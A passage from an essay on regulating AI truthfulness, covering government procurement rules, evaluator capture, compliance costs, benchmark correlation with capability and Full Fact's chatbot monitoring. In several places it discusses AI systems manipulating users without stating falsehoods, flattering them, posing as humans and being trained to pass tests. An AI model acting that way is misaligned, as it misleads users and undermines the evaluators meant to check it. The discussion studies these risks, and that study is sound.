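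Defenders argue that the government is entitled to refuse a product that distorts the facts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protecting Americans from AI answers that put ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The distinction between buying and regulating is fair, though less sharp when the buyer is as large as the federal government. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) adds that the order directs OMB to take technical limitations into account.

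Critics mainly object that the principles are vague. GSA has been drafting its own standard contract terms, beginning with *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). On 3 August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked the agency to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements from an updated draft, calling them ill-defined. EPIC (2026) acknowledges that GSA had substantially improved the draft in other ways, such as by adding safeguards for privacy and government data.

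The critics are right that defining the requirement with terms like "objectivity" and "ideological dogmas" gives an official much more room for judgement than a list of prohibited falsehoods would. But a vendor gets a chance to correct a problem before losing its contract, so an official cannot immediately drop it over one unwelcome answer. How much the discretion matters will depend on which cases agencies choose to pursue.

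### Truthful outputs in other laws

The Trump administration has also used truthfulness as an argument against state laws. In an executive order of 11 December 2025 on national AI policy, the president claimed that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. He directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Applying that phrase requires knowing which outputs are truthful, which is easy for a chatbot's statement about a historical date. But when a model predicts which job applicants will perform well, the state and the developer may disagree about whether its predictions were accurate before the changes.

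The European Union's rules focus on accuracy for particular uses. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy once the relevant duties apply. Providers must declare that level and how they measured it, but the Act sets no universal pass mark. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A chatbot that invents a birthday for someone living in the EU may therefore raise a legal problem under that law, which does not cover errors about other subjects, such as the date of a medieval battle.

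China's rules combine accuracy requirements with political control. Under its 2023 rules, providers of public generative AI services must improve the accuracy and reliability of their systems' output and uphold "core socialist values". A supporting technical standard, first published in 2024, sets a pass mark. Reviewers sample the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The standard's list of risks includes political content as well as inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medical information. The score therefore does not measure truthfulness, because an answer can fail for being politically unwelcome even if it is true.

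### Several evaluators instead of one

Evans and colleagues suggest that dividing the authority among several evaluating bodies would make it harder for any one group to control, but they admit that having more bodies also makes it more likely that someone captures at least one.

When several bodies test AI systems for truthfulness, the risk from capture depends on how their verdicts are combined. Suppose each of five bodies has an independent 20 per cent chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single body. If every body can veto a system, one captured body is enough to block it, so five bodies are much worse than one. If a majority decides, at least three must be captured, which has a chance of about 6 per cent. If a developer needs approval from only one body and can choose which, it will look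 for the most lenient.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because a government that can put pressure on one body can often put pressure on all of them. One critic of the proposal thinks most influential evaluators are already captured to some degree. On that view, having more bodies helps because one might escape capture. If each had an 80 per cent chance of capture, the chance that at least one of five remained free would be 67 per cent, but users would still have to work out which one.

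Competing bodies could also divide the public. In the discussion of Evans and colleagues' proposal, one participant feared that each political camp would have its own internet, censors and propaganda. Another suggestion was to let people choose whether to use a standard and which evaluator to trust. That avoids imposing one official truth. But Collman expects standards to gain influence by appealing to users and serving the organisations behind them, which only sometimes favours the more truthful standard.

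Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised evaluation, as on Wikipedia or in prediction markets, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. A government, company or other group that wants to control the result then has to influence many scattered people who may be hard to identify. Decentralisation does little about popular false beliefs, however, as Collman points out, because the evaluators may share them.

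### Dissent with caveats and rulings open to revision

Another safeguard is to let AI systems disagree with the authority. Evans and colleagues would permit hedged claims, and suggest that a system could say that adjudicators would probably judge a claim false, then present the evidence so that the adjudicators could reconsider. They regard a ban on expressing certain opinions, even when a system attaches caveats, as a warning sign that a standard is becoming harmful.

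This depends on people accepting the version with caveats. One critic noted that people often disagree about whether a question is controversial, and that partisans may regard even a hedged statement as hateful or made in bad faith. Caveats could also become so common that users ignore them, as they ignore terms of service. Evans and colleagues reply that constant caveats would irritate users, which gives developers a reason to use them sparingly. But developers could also respond by dropping an unpopular claim altogether, since that removes the caveat too.

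Rulings should also change when the evidence changes. Evans and colleagues would have the adjudicators rely on outside evidence instead of precedent, publish detailed reasons in at least some cases and mark many judgements as provisional. Developers could submit evidence in their systems' defence, and the adjudicators could cancel the penalty for a statement that later proved true.

The adjudicators would also need to review old rulings without waiting for a new dispute. Once they penalise a claim, developers will train their systems not to make it, so nobody may bring another case. In the pesticide example, the ruling could stand for years because every certified system had stopped contradicting it. Regular reviews would help, but they cost money, and adjudicators who were captured or shared the false belief could look at the evidence again and reach the same conclusion.

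All these safeguards depend on evaluators being able to understand the evidence. Evans and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to understand some subjects better than human experts do. If evaluators penalised claims they could not check, users would lose access to that knowledge. Accepting such claims would let a system lie about those subjects without penalty. One possible solution is to use trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones, but evaluators would first need a way to establish that a system can be trusted on questions they cannot answer themselves.

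## Compliance costs and diverted research effort

A truthfulness standard has drawbacks even if nobody has captured it. Developers have to meet it and prove that they do, and users lose some statements that were false but useful. Researchers who work on passing the test also have less time for other problems, such as systems that manipulate people without stating falsehoods.

### The price of complying

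Evans and colleagues expect a truthfulness standard to bring the costs of developing truthful systems, setting up institutions to judge them, and enforcing the rules. They accept that these costs would make AI more expensive to deploy and would price some applications out of the market, but they do not estimate the amounts.

Figures for checking answers by hand give a rough estimate of what testing would cost. A developer needs about 3,000 error-free claims to support a stated error rate below one in a thousand. Reviewing them would take 250 hours at the pace of the students who checked HalluHard's judge, and would cost $25,000 if a checker costs $100 an hour. Doing this in ten subjects for four releases a year would cost $1 million annually. If the answers were short, the annual cost would be $480,000, at the $4 per answer that Chen and colleagues cite.

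Either sum is trivial for a company like OpenAI. But testing costs the same however many people use the system, so $1 million comes to 10 cents per user for a chatbot with ten million users and $200 per user for a specialised one with 5,000. The estimate also leaves out the cost of making the system more truthful. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought that small changes, such as better instructions to the model, might bring large improvements, but that such improvements might instead require a major investment in training on human judgements.

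Such costs favour large companies, and Evans and colleagues worry that established firms would lobby to keep them high to shut out competitors. If all firms in an industry must meet the same standard, they pass most of the expense on to customers, but some industries would still find compliance harder than others. A car manufacturer can easily verify what its chatbot says about fuel consumption. A public health agency that wanted to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne would have faced a greater risk of a penalty.

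One way to hold costs down is a regulatory market, in which a government sets the required result and licenses private regulators, who compete to enforce it cheaply. But developers may prefer the most lenient regulator to the most efficient one, so the government has to keep checking the regulators' work.

Evans and colleagues defend the expense by comparing it with the cost of users verifying every important statement themselves. A standard costs a lot to set up, but verification costs grow with the number of statements. Suppose a standard costs $50 million a year and each check takes $1 worth of a user's time. The standard then pays for itself once it saves 50 million checks a year, which is not many for a chatbot that answers a million questions a day. However, this saving depends on users being able to skip those checks safely, which an imperfect standard allows for only some answers.

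They would also adjust the standard to what current systems can do, so that it rarely prevents ordinary uses. Where a falsehood could do great harm, they would require a minimum level of truthfulness regardless of current abilities, and would think it good if no system could yet meet it.

### When evasion is cheaper

A standard can also cost much more to follow than to evade, which lets unscrupulous companies undercut honest ones. Evans and colleagues conclude that the expected penalty for breaking the rules has to exceed the cost of following them.

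If compliance costs $1 million a year and a company that ignores the rules has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the fine has to be more than $20 million for compliance to be less expensive. With a fine of $5 million, a company that ignores the rules would pay $250,000 on average, which is $750,000 less than the cost of compliance.

Collman points out that no single level of fine works well if it depends only on how false a statement is. A trivial mistake that earns the company nothing draws the same fine as an equally false statement that earns it millions. To deter a lie worth $2 million at a 5 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed $40 million. A travel company whose chatbot made ten harmless but equally false statements in a year could expect to pay $20 million for them. A fine low enough for the travel company to survive would not deter the profitable lie. Different fines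 for different industries would help a little, but Collman thinks the problem can't be solved without somehow measuring harm, which Evans and colleagues want to avoid.

Another easy way to evade a standard for AI systems is to have the system pose as a human online. Evans and colleagues suggest that bans on such impersonation might help, if someone finds a way to enforce them. Without enforceable bans, a certificate would still stop an uncertified system from passing itself off as a certified one.

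### Falsehoods that help people

Some false statements are useful even when everybody knows they are false. Novels are full of them, and teachers give children simplified explanations that are not strictly true. Evans and colleagues would allow an AI system to make such statements with a caveat, such as announcing a story before telling it. The caveat has to be limited in scope, because "I am going to tell you a story" should not excuse a falsehood a week later.

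Collman sees two weaknesses in caveats. People may increasingly read AI answers through software that shortens them, and that software is likely to cut the caveats first. Labeling a story as fiction also doesn't stop it from changing what readers believe about the real world, since a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. He would judge a simplified explanation by whether it suits the reader's purpose, but an evaluator who sees only the text cannot know that purpose.

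Other falsehoods are useful only if the listener believes them. Evans and colleagues give the examples of protecting a whistleblower's identity, undercover police work, a counsellor who tells a patient something untrue to prevent self-harm, and white lies about a haircut. A caveat would defeat their purpose, so Evans and colleagues propose other remedies.

An AI assistant that must not lie can protect its user's privacy mainly by refusing to comment. Suppose an employer asks an employee's assistant whether she is looking for another job. If the assistant answers "no" when she isn't looking and refuses to answer when she is, the refusal reveals that she is looking. It protects her only if it refuses every time, including when a truthful "no" would have helped her. Social norms could also help if asking the assistant came to seem as intrusive as asking the employee, and legislators could forbid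 some questions.

For the remaining cases, Evans and colleagues would consider tightly controlled exceptions, such as letting the police use an untruthful system with a court order. A regulator could include the exceptions from the start or add them one at a time after studying each. Systems might still have to be truthful about the general circumstances in which they are allowed to state falsehoods.

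These remedies should work well for fiction and for most private information. They help the counsellor less, who may have only a few seconds to reply and cannot refuse to comment without alarming the patient. Losing white lies may do little harm, given the trouble that GPT-4o's flattery caused OpenAI.

### Paying for one task out of several

The harm to research is harder to see, because it consists of work that nobody does. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which examines how an employer should pay a worker when only some of the worker's tasks can be measured. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

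In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer chooses how strongly to reward the measured one. If the worker does some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it, and we ignore the worker's dislike of risky pay, the best strength for the reward is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The formula therefore subtracts the value of the work displaced from the value of the work gained.

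Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable, with B₁ and B₂ both equal to 1. If measured work displaces no unmeasured work, the reward should be 1, the full value of the measured work. If each unit displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the reward should fall to 0.5. If each unit displaces a whole unit, the employer should offer no reward and pay a fixed wage. If each unit instead leads the worker to do half a unit more of the unmeasured work, the best reward rises to 1.5.

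Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner can measure when the work is finished but not the builder's care or helpful advice, and a bonus for finishing on time would draw effort away from care and advice.

An AI laboratory faces a similar choice between raising its factual accuracy score, which is easy to measure, and studying honesty or manipulation, where progress is much harder to measure. *Truthful and honest AI* describes a typical honesty experiment, in which researchers would train a translation model to answer questions honestly about German and Spanish, then test whether it also answers honestly about French. The result would help show whether honesty learned on questions people can check carries over to questions they cannot, but it would not raise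 the laboratory's score on any test of factual accuracy.

Suppose a buyer offers a $20 million contract for a system that reaches a certain score. By moving three researchers from the translation experiment to factual accuracy, the laboratory can raise its chance of passing from 60 to 80 per cent. The move is worth $4 million to the laboratory, so it will probably make the move unless it values the experiment more highly. It has no financial reason to consider the experiment's value to everyone else. If the laboratory already had a 98 per cent chance of passing, and the move added one percentage point, the move would be worth only $200,000. A pass mark should therefore divert most effort at laboratories that are close to it, while a public ranking also gives the leader a reason to keep improving its score.

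Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for the employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the others to a second worker on a fixed wage. A laboratory could likewise give honesty research a separate team with its own budget. If that budget covered only salaries, the two teams would still compete for computing power.

How much effort a release threshold diverts from honesty research depends on whether work on factual accuracy makes work on honesty harder or easier, and by how much (C₁₂). Nobody has estimated this for AI research. Both kinds of work use human feedback, adversarial testing and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. If progress on one makes the other easier, rewarding accuracy could increase honesty research.

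### Truthfulness research as practice for alignment

Jacob Hilton, who helped create TruthfulQA, argued that building truthful language models would be practice for aligning far more capable systems with what people want. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022), a post he wrote while working at OpenAI, he proposed building models that are useful and competitive with the best rivals, and that rarely state negligent falsehoods.

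His target was demanding. In ordinary use, no more than 0.1 per cent of a system's unhedged claims should be negligent falsehoods, and 90 per cent of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to make it produce one within ten exchanges.

Hilton chose negligent falsehoods because they are failures of alignment rather than knowledge. The system could have avoided them, and its developers wanted it to. Truthful models also resemble the harder problem in that they have to compete with less careful rivals and their rare failures matter. People also cannot supervise them just by approving answers that look good. Hilton had seen signs of this with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web.

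He expected the work to produce better methods of learning from human feedback and ways for AI systems to help people judge answers. It should also show whether a capable model stays honest when developers train it for other goals. Evans adds that if a system reliably reported the consequences of its own actions, developers could use its reports in training, including for actions too complex for people to assess.

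Collman thinks some research on truthfulness is worthwhile but suspects that most of it is an inefficient use of talented people, though he allows that he may be missing something. His reason is that the harm would shift from lying to subtler manipulation. He is less sceptical of research on truthfulness in a broader sense than of standards.

One reader of Hilton's post raised a related worry, that researchers would get honest answers to most human questions with obvious methods and then treat the remainder as unimportant. If a model answered honestly 98 per cent of the time, people might conclude that alignment was 98 per cent solved, when the last 2 per cent contained almost all of the difficulty. Hilton agreed that this could happen and that the value of the work might depend on avoiding it. He said that researchers would search for tasks that provoke falsehoods and train the model on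 them. The reader still objected that this only extends the range of situations the model has seen, and that learning to resist malicious teenagers is poor preparation for a world transformed by new technology.

Another reader suggested that methods which keep simple systems truthful might stop working on smarter ones. Hilton accepted that his approach is less useful if capabilities jump suddenly, since researchers would have less chance to notice a method failing. He listed other conditions, including that transformative AI was 10 to 40 years away and that alignment would not need vastly more theory.

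He also considered whether other people would do the work anyway, and in 2022 he thought that nobody outside the alignment community was likely to start working on negligent falsehoods soon. That prediction has held up poorly, at least for factual errors in general. Companies now advertise low hallucination rates, and customers choose models partly by them. A researcher who wants to do work the market will not do therefore has less reason to work on factual accuracy than in 2022, but as much reason as before to study honesty where people cannot check the answers.

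Hilton made a more modest case for truthful models than his critics sometimes assume. He recommended them as part of a mixed portfolio, and thought it plausible that projects designed to test one particular alignment method were the most valuable at the margin.

### Truthfulness scores and general capability

Another objection is that work on truthfulness may amount to work on general capability. One safety research agenda focuses on honesty instead for this reason. A truthful system has to be accurate as well as honest and well calibrated, and making a system more accurate largely means making it more capable. The agenda's designers would rather not speed up capabilities, and companies have plenty of reasons to improve accuracy without help from safety researchers.

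One reply accepted the overlap but pointed to two benefits that honesty alone does not provide. Truthful systems could help counter automated persuasion and propaganda. The ability to check claims is also essential to some plans for supervising advanced AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge. Hilton similarly accepted some work on capabilities that improve truthfulness, provided that they did not become the main focus. For example, WebGPT's ability to search was a capability, but it let the system cite references, which made its answers easier to check.

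In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much safety benchmarks overlap with capability. They measured capability by combining 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into the single scale on which the models differed most, which captured 71 per cent of the variation in scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched, with 1 for a perfect match.

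For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Developers used MT-Bench, in which AI judges rate conversations, as a measure of alignment, but its scores correlated with capability at 0.79. Truthfulness also correlated strongly with capability. The study's title is a term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

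Suppose each additional point on a capability scale usually comes with 8 more points on a truthfulness benchmark. A developer releases a model that is 2 points more capable than its last one and announces a truthfulness score 18 points higher. The rise in capability accounts for 16 of those points, so at most 2 are due to any special effort to make the model truthful. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability, which would let buyers make this correction.

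The models are now old, and a correlation across models does not show what happens when a developer tries to improve truthfulness in one of them. Users benefit from fewer falsehoods whatever the cause, so the score can still be useful to them even if the correlation is high. The correlation matters more to research funders, because the next generation of models may bring much of the same improvement anyway. Honesty under pressure appears to be different, since on the MASK benchmark it tended to get worse as computing power increased.

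### Where the effort has gone

Kalai and colleagues describe developers as competing mainly on general benchmarks that reward guessing. They cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which observed that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". The concern that truthfulness scores draw effort away from honesty depends on nearly the opposite situation, in which developers care a great deal about those scores.

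This is why they doubt that more hallucination tests would help. One test is enough to fix a habit such as starting too many answers with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on almost all of them.

A release threshold could change how developers divide their research effort, because they cannot ignore a test that blocks a sale. Some of the effort spent on passing the test might then come from capability work rather than from research on honesty. Evans and colleagues also argue that the market supplies too little research on truthful systems, since competitors can copy the results and much of the benefit goes to society. If so, a standard could lead to research that would not otherwise happen.

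None of these sources measures how much research effort truthfulness scores have diverted, or from what. The economic model explains why diversion might happen, and the correlations show that a higher score can be weak evidence of safety work, but neither shows how laboratories spend their time. To measure diversion, researchers would need to know how many staff and how much computing power each laboratory devoted to factual accuracy, honesty and manipulation before and after a threshold took effect, and compare the change with that at laboratories that did not face a threshold. Counting published papers would be easier but would miss most of the work that companies do in private.

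## Whether an imperfect standard is better than none

The flaws of a truthfulness standard are a reason to reject it only if people would be better off with no standard. Without one, people would still use AI systems that state falsehoods, and developers would decide how many falsehoods to remove, mostly based on what customers notice and pay for.

### The case for acting with current measures

Customers cannot reward a company for removing falsehoods they would not have noticed. Suppose a company could remove 100,000 falsehoods a year from its chatbot's answers for $300,000, and each falsehood costs a user $5 on average. Removing them would be worthwhile because it would save users $500,000. But if users notice only one falsehood in ten, and the company loses $5 in revenue for each one they notice, it would gain only $50,000 and would not spend the money. Some of the harm also falls on people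 who never used the chatbot, such as a patient whose relative passes on bad advice, and who therefore cannot punish the company by switching to a rival.

Some evidence suggests that users miss falsehoods. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the second International AI Safety Report found that people follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Even people who try to check answers may find it difficult. The start-up Oumi analysed Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, for the New York Times. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the answers were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56 per cent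 of the correct ones.

Popularity also seems to be a poor guide to quality. In a test that the British consumer group Which? describes in *Can you trust AI?*, ChatGPT had the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in the group's survey used it. This is weak evidence, because people also choose a chatbot for its price or out of habit. Developers advertise falling hallucination rates, so the market supplies some truthfulness, but probably too little on subjects where users cannot check the answers.

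Supporters can also argue that rules will come whether or not researchers help write them. The US government already requires the language models it buys to be truth-seeking but does not say how to test for this, and China has a pass mark that combines accuracy with political criteria. If people who understand the measures refuse to work on standards, others will write them with less care.

Finally, a standard can be lenient at first. A first version might cover only plain falsehoods in one field, with a pass mark that most leading systems already reach. It would block few useful products. Evaluators would learn which tests developers can game before much depended on the results, and could then raise the pass mark.

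### Collman's replies

Collman believes that adopting such standards soon would do more harm than good. If a standard is inevitable, he agrees that people should push for the least harmful version and help design it. But before accepting that one is inevitable, he would argue against standards and try to reach a consensus. He also thinks powerful interests are more likely to manipulate an existing standard than to invent one. If so, a carefully designed standard could give them an opportunity they would not have created themselves.

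Governments have nonetheless written rules without waiting for researchers to propose a scheme. A consensus against standards might still prevent a general certificate for truthful AI. But US federal purchasing rules already cover truthfulness, so the only option there is Collman's own fallback of improving a bad rule.

Collman also warns that companies would have a respectable excuse to reject a voluntary standard that penalises falsehoods by how false they are: they could say that they prefer to minimise harm directly. Customers would struggle to tell whether a company that said this had good or bad intentions.

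He thinks starting with a low pass mark and raising it is not enough. More capable systems can manipulate people with fewer methods, so a standard has to cover more kinds of misleading behaviour as systems improve. Raising the mark from 95 to 99 per cent on a test of explicit claims would not stop a system from misleading people by omission.

One reader of Collman's critique suggested that a standard could help with present-day systems even if it fails with much stronger ones. The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues gives this some support, since its small models made many openly false claims. The reader acknowledged that nobody has a reliable way to tell when a system has become too capable for the standard. The scores would not show this either, because a system that can mislead people without stating falsehoods would pass easily. A standard for weak systems therefore needs an expiry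 date or a separate test for manipulation.

Collman himself sees one possible benefit in a narrow standard. If chatbots' explicit claims became very reliable but the chatbots were still noticeably manipulative in other ways, users might learn that AI systems mislead people when they have the incentive and the opportunity. Knowing this could protect users later, when manipulation is too subtle to detect. Collman doubts that most users would learn this lesson, and would rather teach it through harmless demonstrations.

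### One measure, three uses

The damage a flawed measure does depends on what people use it for. For example, a test of 500 questions about drug doses might have mistakes in 15 of its reference answers. A developer might use the test privately to find faults, publish the score, or have to reach a certain score before release.

| Use | Pressure to optimise | What users infer | How someone corrects a mistake in the key |
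|---|---|---|---|
| Private diagnosis | Low, unless managers reward the score | Nothing | An engineer notices it and edits the key |
| Published disclosure | Moderate, and higher if customers follow rankings | That one system is more reliable than another | Outsiders report it, and the publisher rescores every system |
| Release threshold | High for systems near the pass mark | That someone has judged the system safe to rely on | The authority amends the rule and reconsiders past decisions |

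Using a test for private diagnosis distorts a system least, but it also protects outsiders least, because the developer can ignore a bad result without anyone else knowing.

Disclosure lets outsiders examine the test if the publisher also releases the questions. Turner and Kurzeja found the shortcuts in TruthfulQA this way, and its creators then issued a new version. But old scores stay in circulation after a correction, and a developer can still release a system that has a very poor score.

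A threshold can stop it, but using one makes mistakes in the test much harder to undo. A developer whose system failed because of the 15 wrong answers may have lost a contract by the time anyone notices the errors, and developers who trained their systems to repeat those answers will have to retrain.

Whether a threshold is worth these problems depends on which systems it blocks. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, 20 of them unreliable, and the test blocks 12 of the unreliable systems and 8 of the 80 reliable ones. Let H be the harm from releasing an unreliable system and V the value lost by blocking a reliable one. The threshold does more good than harm if 12H > 8V, or H is more than two thirds of V. Systems that recommend drug doses easily meet this condition.

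After developers have spent a few years training systems to pass the test, only 4 of the 20 unreliable systems might fail, while 8 reliable ones still do. The threshold is then worth requiring only if H is more than twice V. If a pass also makes users less careful, so that each of the 16 unreliable systems that get through does 25 per cent more harm, the extra harm is 16 × 0.25H = 4H. That cancels the 4H the threshold prevents, leaving a net loss of 8V from the blocked reliable systems. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any benefit from greater trust in the reliable systems. Still, a test that is worth requiring in its first year may no longer be by its fourth, so a regulator needs to keep measuring what the test catches.

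### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, publishes results without setting a pass mark. Its 2026 benchmark shows what independent monitoring can and cannot find. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* explains that the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a news report by the Turkish outlet TRT Haber, the test began in mid-July and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. If all five answered all 22 questions every day, they gave about 7,700 answers.

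The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote its own reference answers and marked the chatbots' responses by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, meaning accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness
- consistency between days and between different wordings of a question
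- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them.

In TRT Haber's examples, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won.

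The most instructive error was in a count of migrants who arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the 14,526 up to 1 August and got 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. A user would have needed the daily figures to notice.

Asking every day is the benchmark's main strength, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in seven would pass a single test six times out of seven. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, thinks the real problem is the chatbots' tone, because they sound equally confident whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that has not happened yet.

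Repeating the questions daily does not make up for having only 22 of them. Even if a chatbot answered all 22 correctly every day, its error rate on similar questions could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent, because 70 answers to one question are weak evidence of how it would answer others. The questions are also mainly about British matters, and deciding whether an answer is balanced takes judgement. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises the public an independent assessment of "which AI tools they can trust". The first round can identify particular faults, but it is too small to support such a general verdict.

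Full Fact published the questions and reference answers, so anyone can dispute them. But developers can now train on them, and a chatbot that searches the web may find them. Something similar happened in an earlier trial, in which Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the chatbots said an AI-generated picture of an aeroplane window was real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others stayed wrong. Publishing an error can therefore get it fixed, but a chatbot that has found the correction is not necessarily better at recognising false claims, so later rounds will need new questions.

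Other monitors have reported worse results. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study by the start-up Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and graded the answers with its own AI model. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A reader could take either figure as the failure rate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

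Monitoring by hand can also cover more than one country. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes a project in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, asked four chatbots questions about the news and judged the answers. Such monitoring requires many skilled people, and a developer can still ignore what they find.

### Designs that limit the damage

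Evaluators who want a score to stay informative can keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the exact questions, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. One compromise is to keep each set of questions secret while it is in use and publish it afterwards.

New questions also make it harder to compare scores over time. If a system with a constant error rate of 2 per cent answers two different sets of 500 questions, its results could differ by 1.7 percentage points by chance. A regulator who saw the system's measured error rate rise from 1.5 to 3 per cent could not be sure that the system had become worse. Keeping some questions from one round to the next would reduce this problem, but would give developers more time to discover them.

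Evaluators can also combine several measures that fail in different ways. If an unreliable system has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of three tests, and the tests fail independently, its chance of passing all three is less than 3 per cent. If the tests share the same weakness, the chance could remain 30 per cent. Three AI judges would probably be a poor combination, since Gehrmann found that such judges tend to make the same mistakes. A better combination might be a set of factual questions, a relevance check and a human review of randomly chosen answers. In Chen and colleagues' training experiment, adding relevance discouraged the padding that factual precision alone had missed.

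Requiring more tests also causes more good systems to fail. A good system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests has only an 86 per cent chance of passing them all, so about one such system in seven would fail. The developer also has to pay for all three tests.

A standard limited to subjects with checkable answers leaves less room for disputes about truth. Public services are a good candidate. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, checked chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 prompts against official government sources, Computer Weekly reports. Reference answers still need regular updating, and Full Fact has found that the right answer may depend on where in the UK the user lives. The main drawback is that the standard would not cover contested subjects, where falsehoods may do the most damage. Users might also assume that a chatbot certified for tax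 questions is reliable about medicine.

None of these designs deals with paltering. To do so, evaluators would have to test what people believe after reading an answer. They could randomly assign some people to read a chatbot's description of an investment fund and others to read a neutral fact sheet, then ask both groups how risky the fund is. A chatbot that mentioned only the fund's past returns would do badly, even if every sentence was true. Some experiments have come close to this. Wen and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, and Liang and colleagues measured whether customers made worse choices, but neither experiment was a test for approving products.

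Such tests are expensive. To detect a fall from 65 to 60 per cent in the share of people who judge the risk correctly, an evaluator needs nearly 1,500 people in each of two groups. At $3 a person, one topic costs about $9,000 and 50 topics about $450,000. Someone also has to choose which beliefs to test, and the evaluator has to correct any false beliefs the experiment creates.

The remaining safeguard is to tell users prominently what a pass does not show. A certifier could state that the test covered British tax rules but not medical advice, and did not check for misleading omissions. Printing this on a certificate costs almost nothing, but the experiments on labels suggest that many people would misread or ignore it. Collman thinks clear documentation is nowhere near enough. He would show users the worst manipulation that a certified system can get away with, and ideally let them be misled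 and then realise it, where no great harm would result. To prepare users for future systems, experimenters could give a current system hidden information that imitates a capability it does not yet have.

Collman doubts that organisations behind standards will do this willingly, because they benefit from appearing reliable. Vivid demonstrations might also make people distrust accurate answers. He would accept that risk because he thinks too little trust is easier to correct than too much.

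### Liability for particular false statements

Courts can penalise falsehoods without scoring the system that produced them. Two Munich publishing companies sued Google after its AI Overviews linked them to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, the regional court barred Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

The overviews appeared in January when someone searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices, then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it linked to, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

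The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

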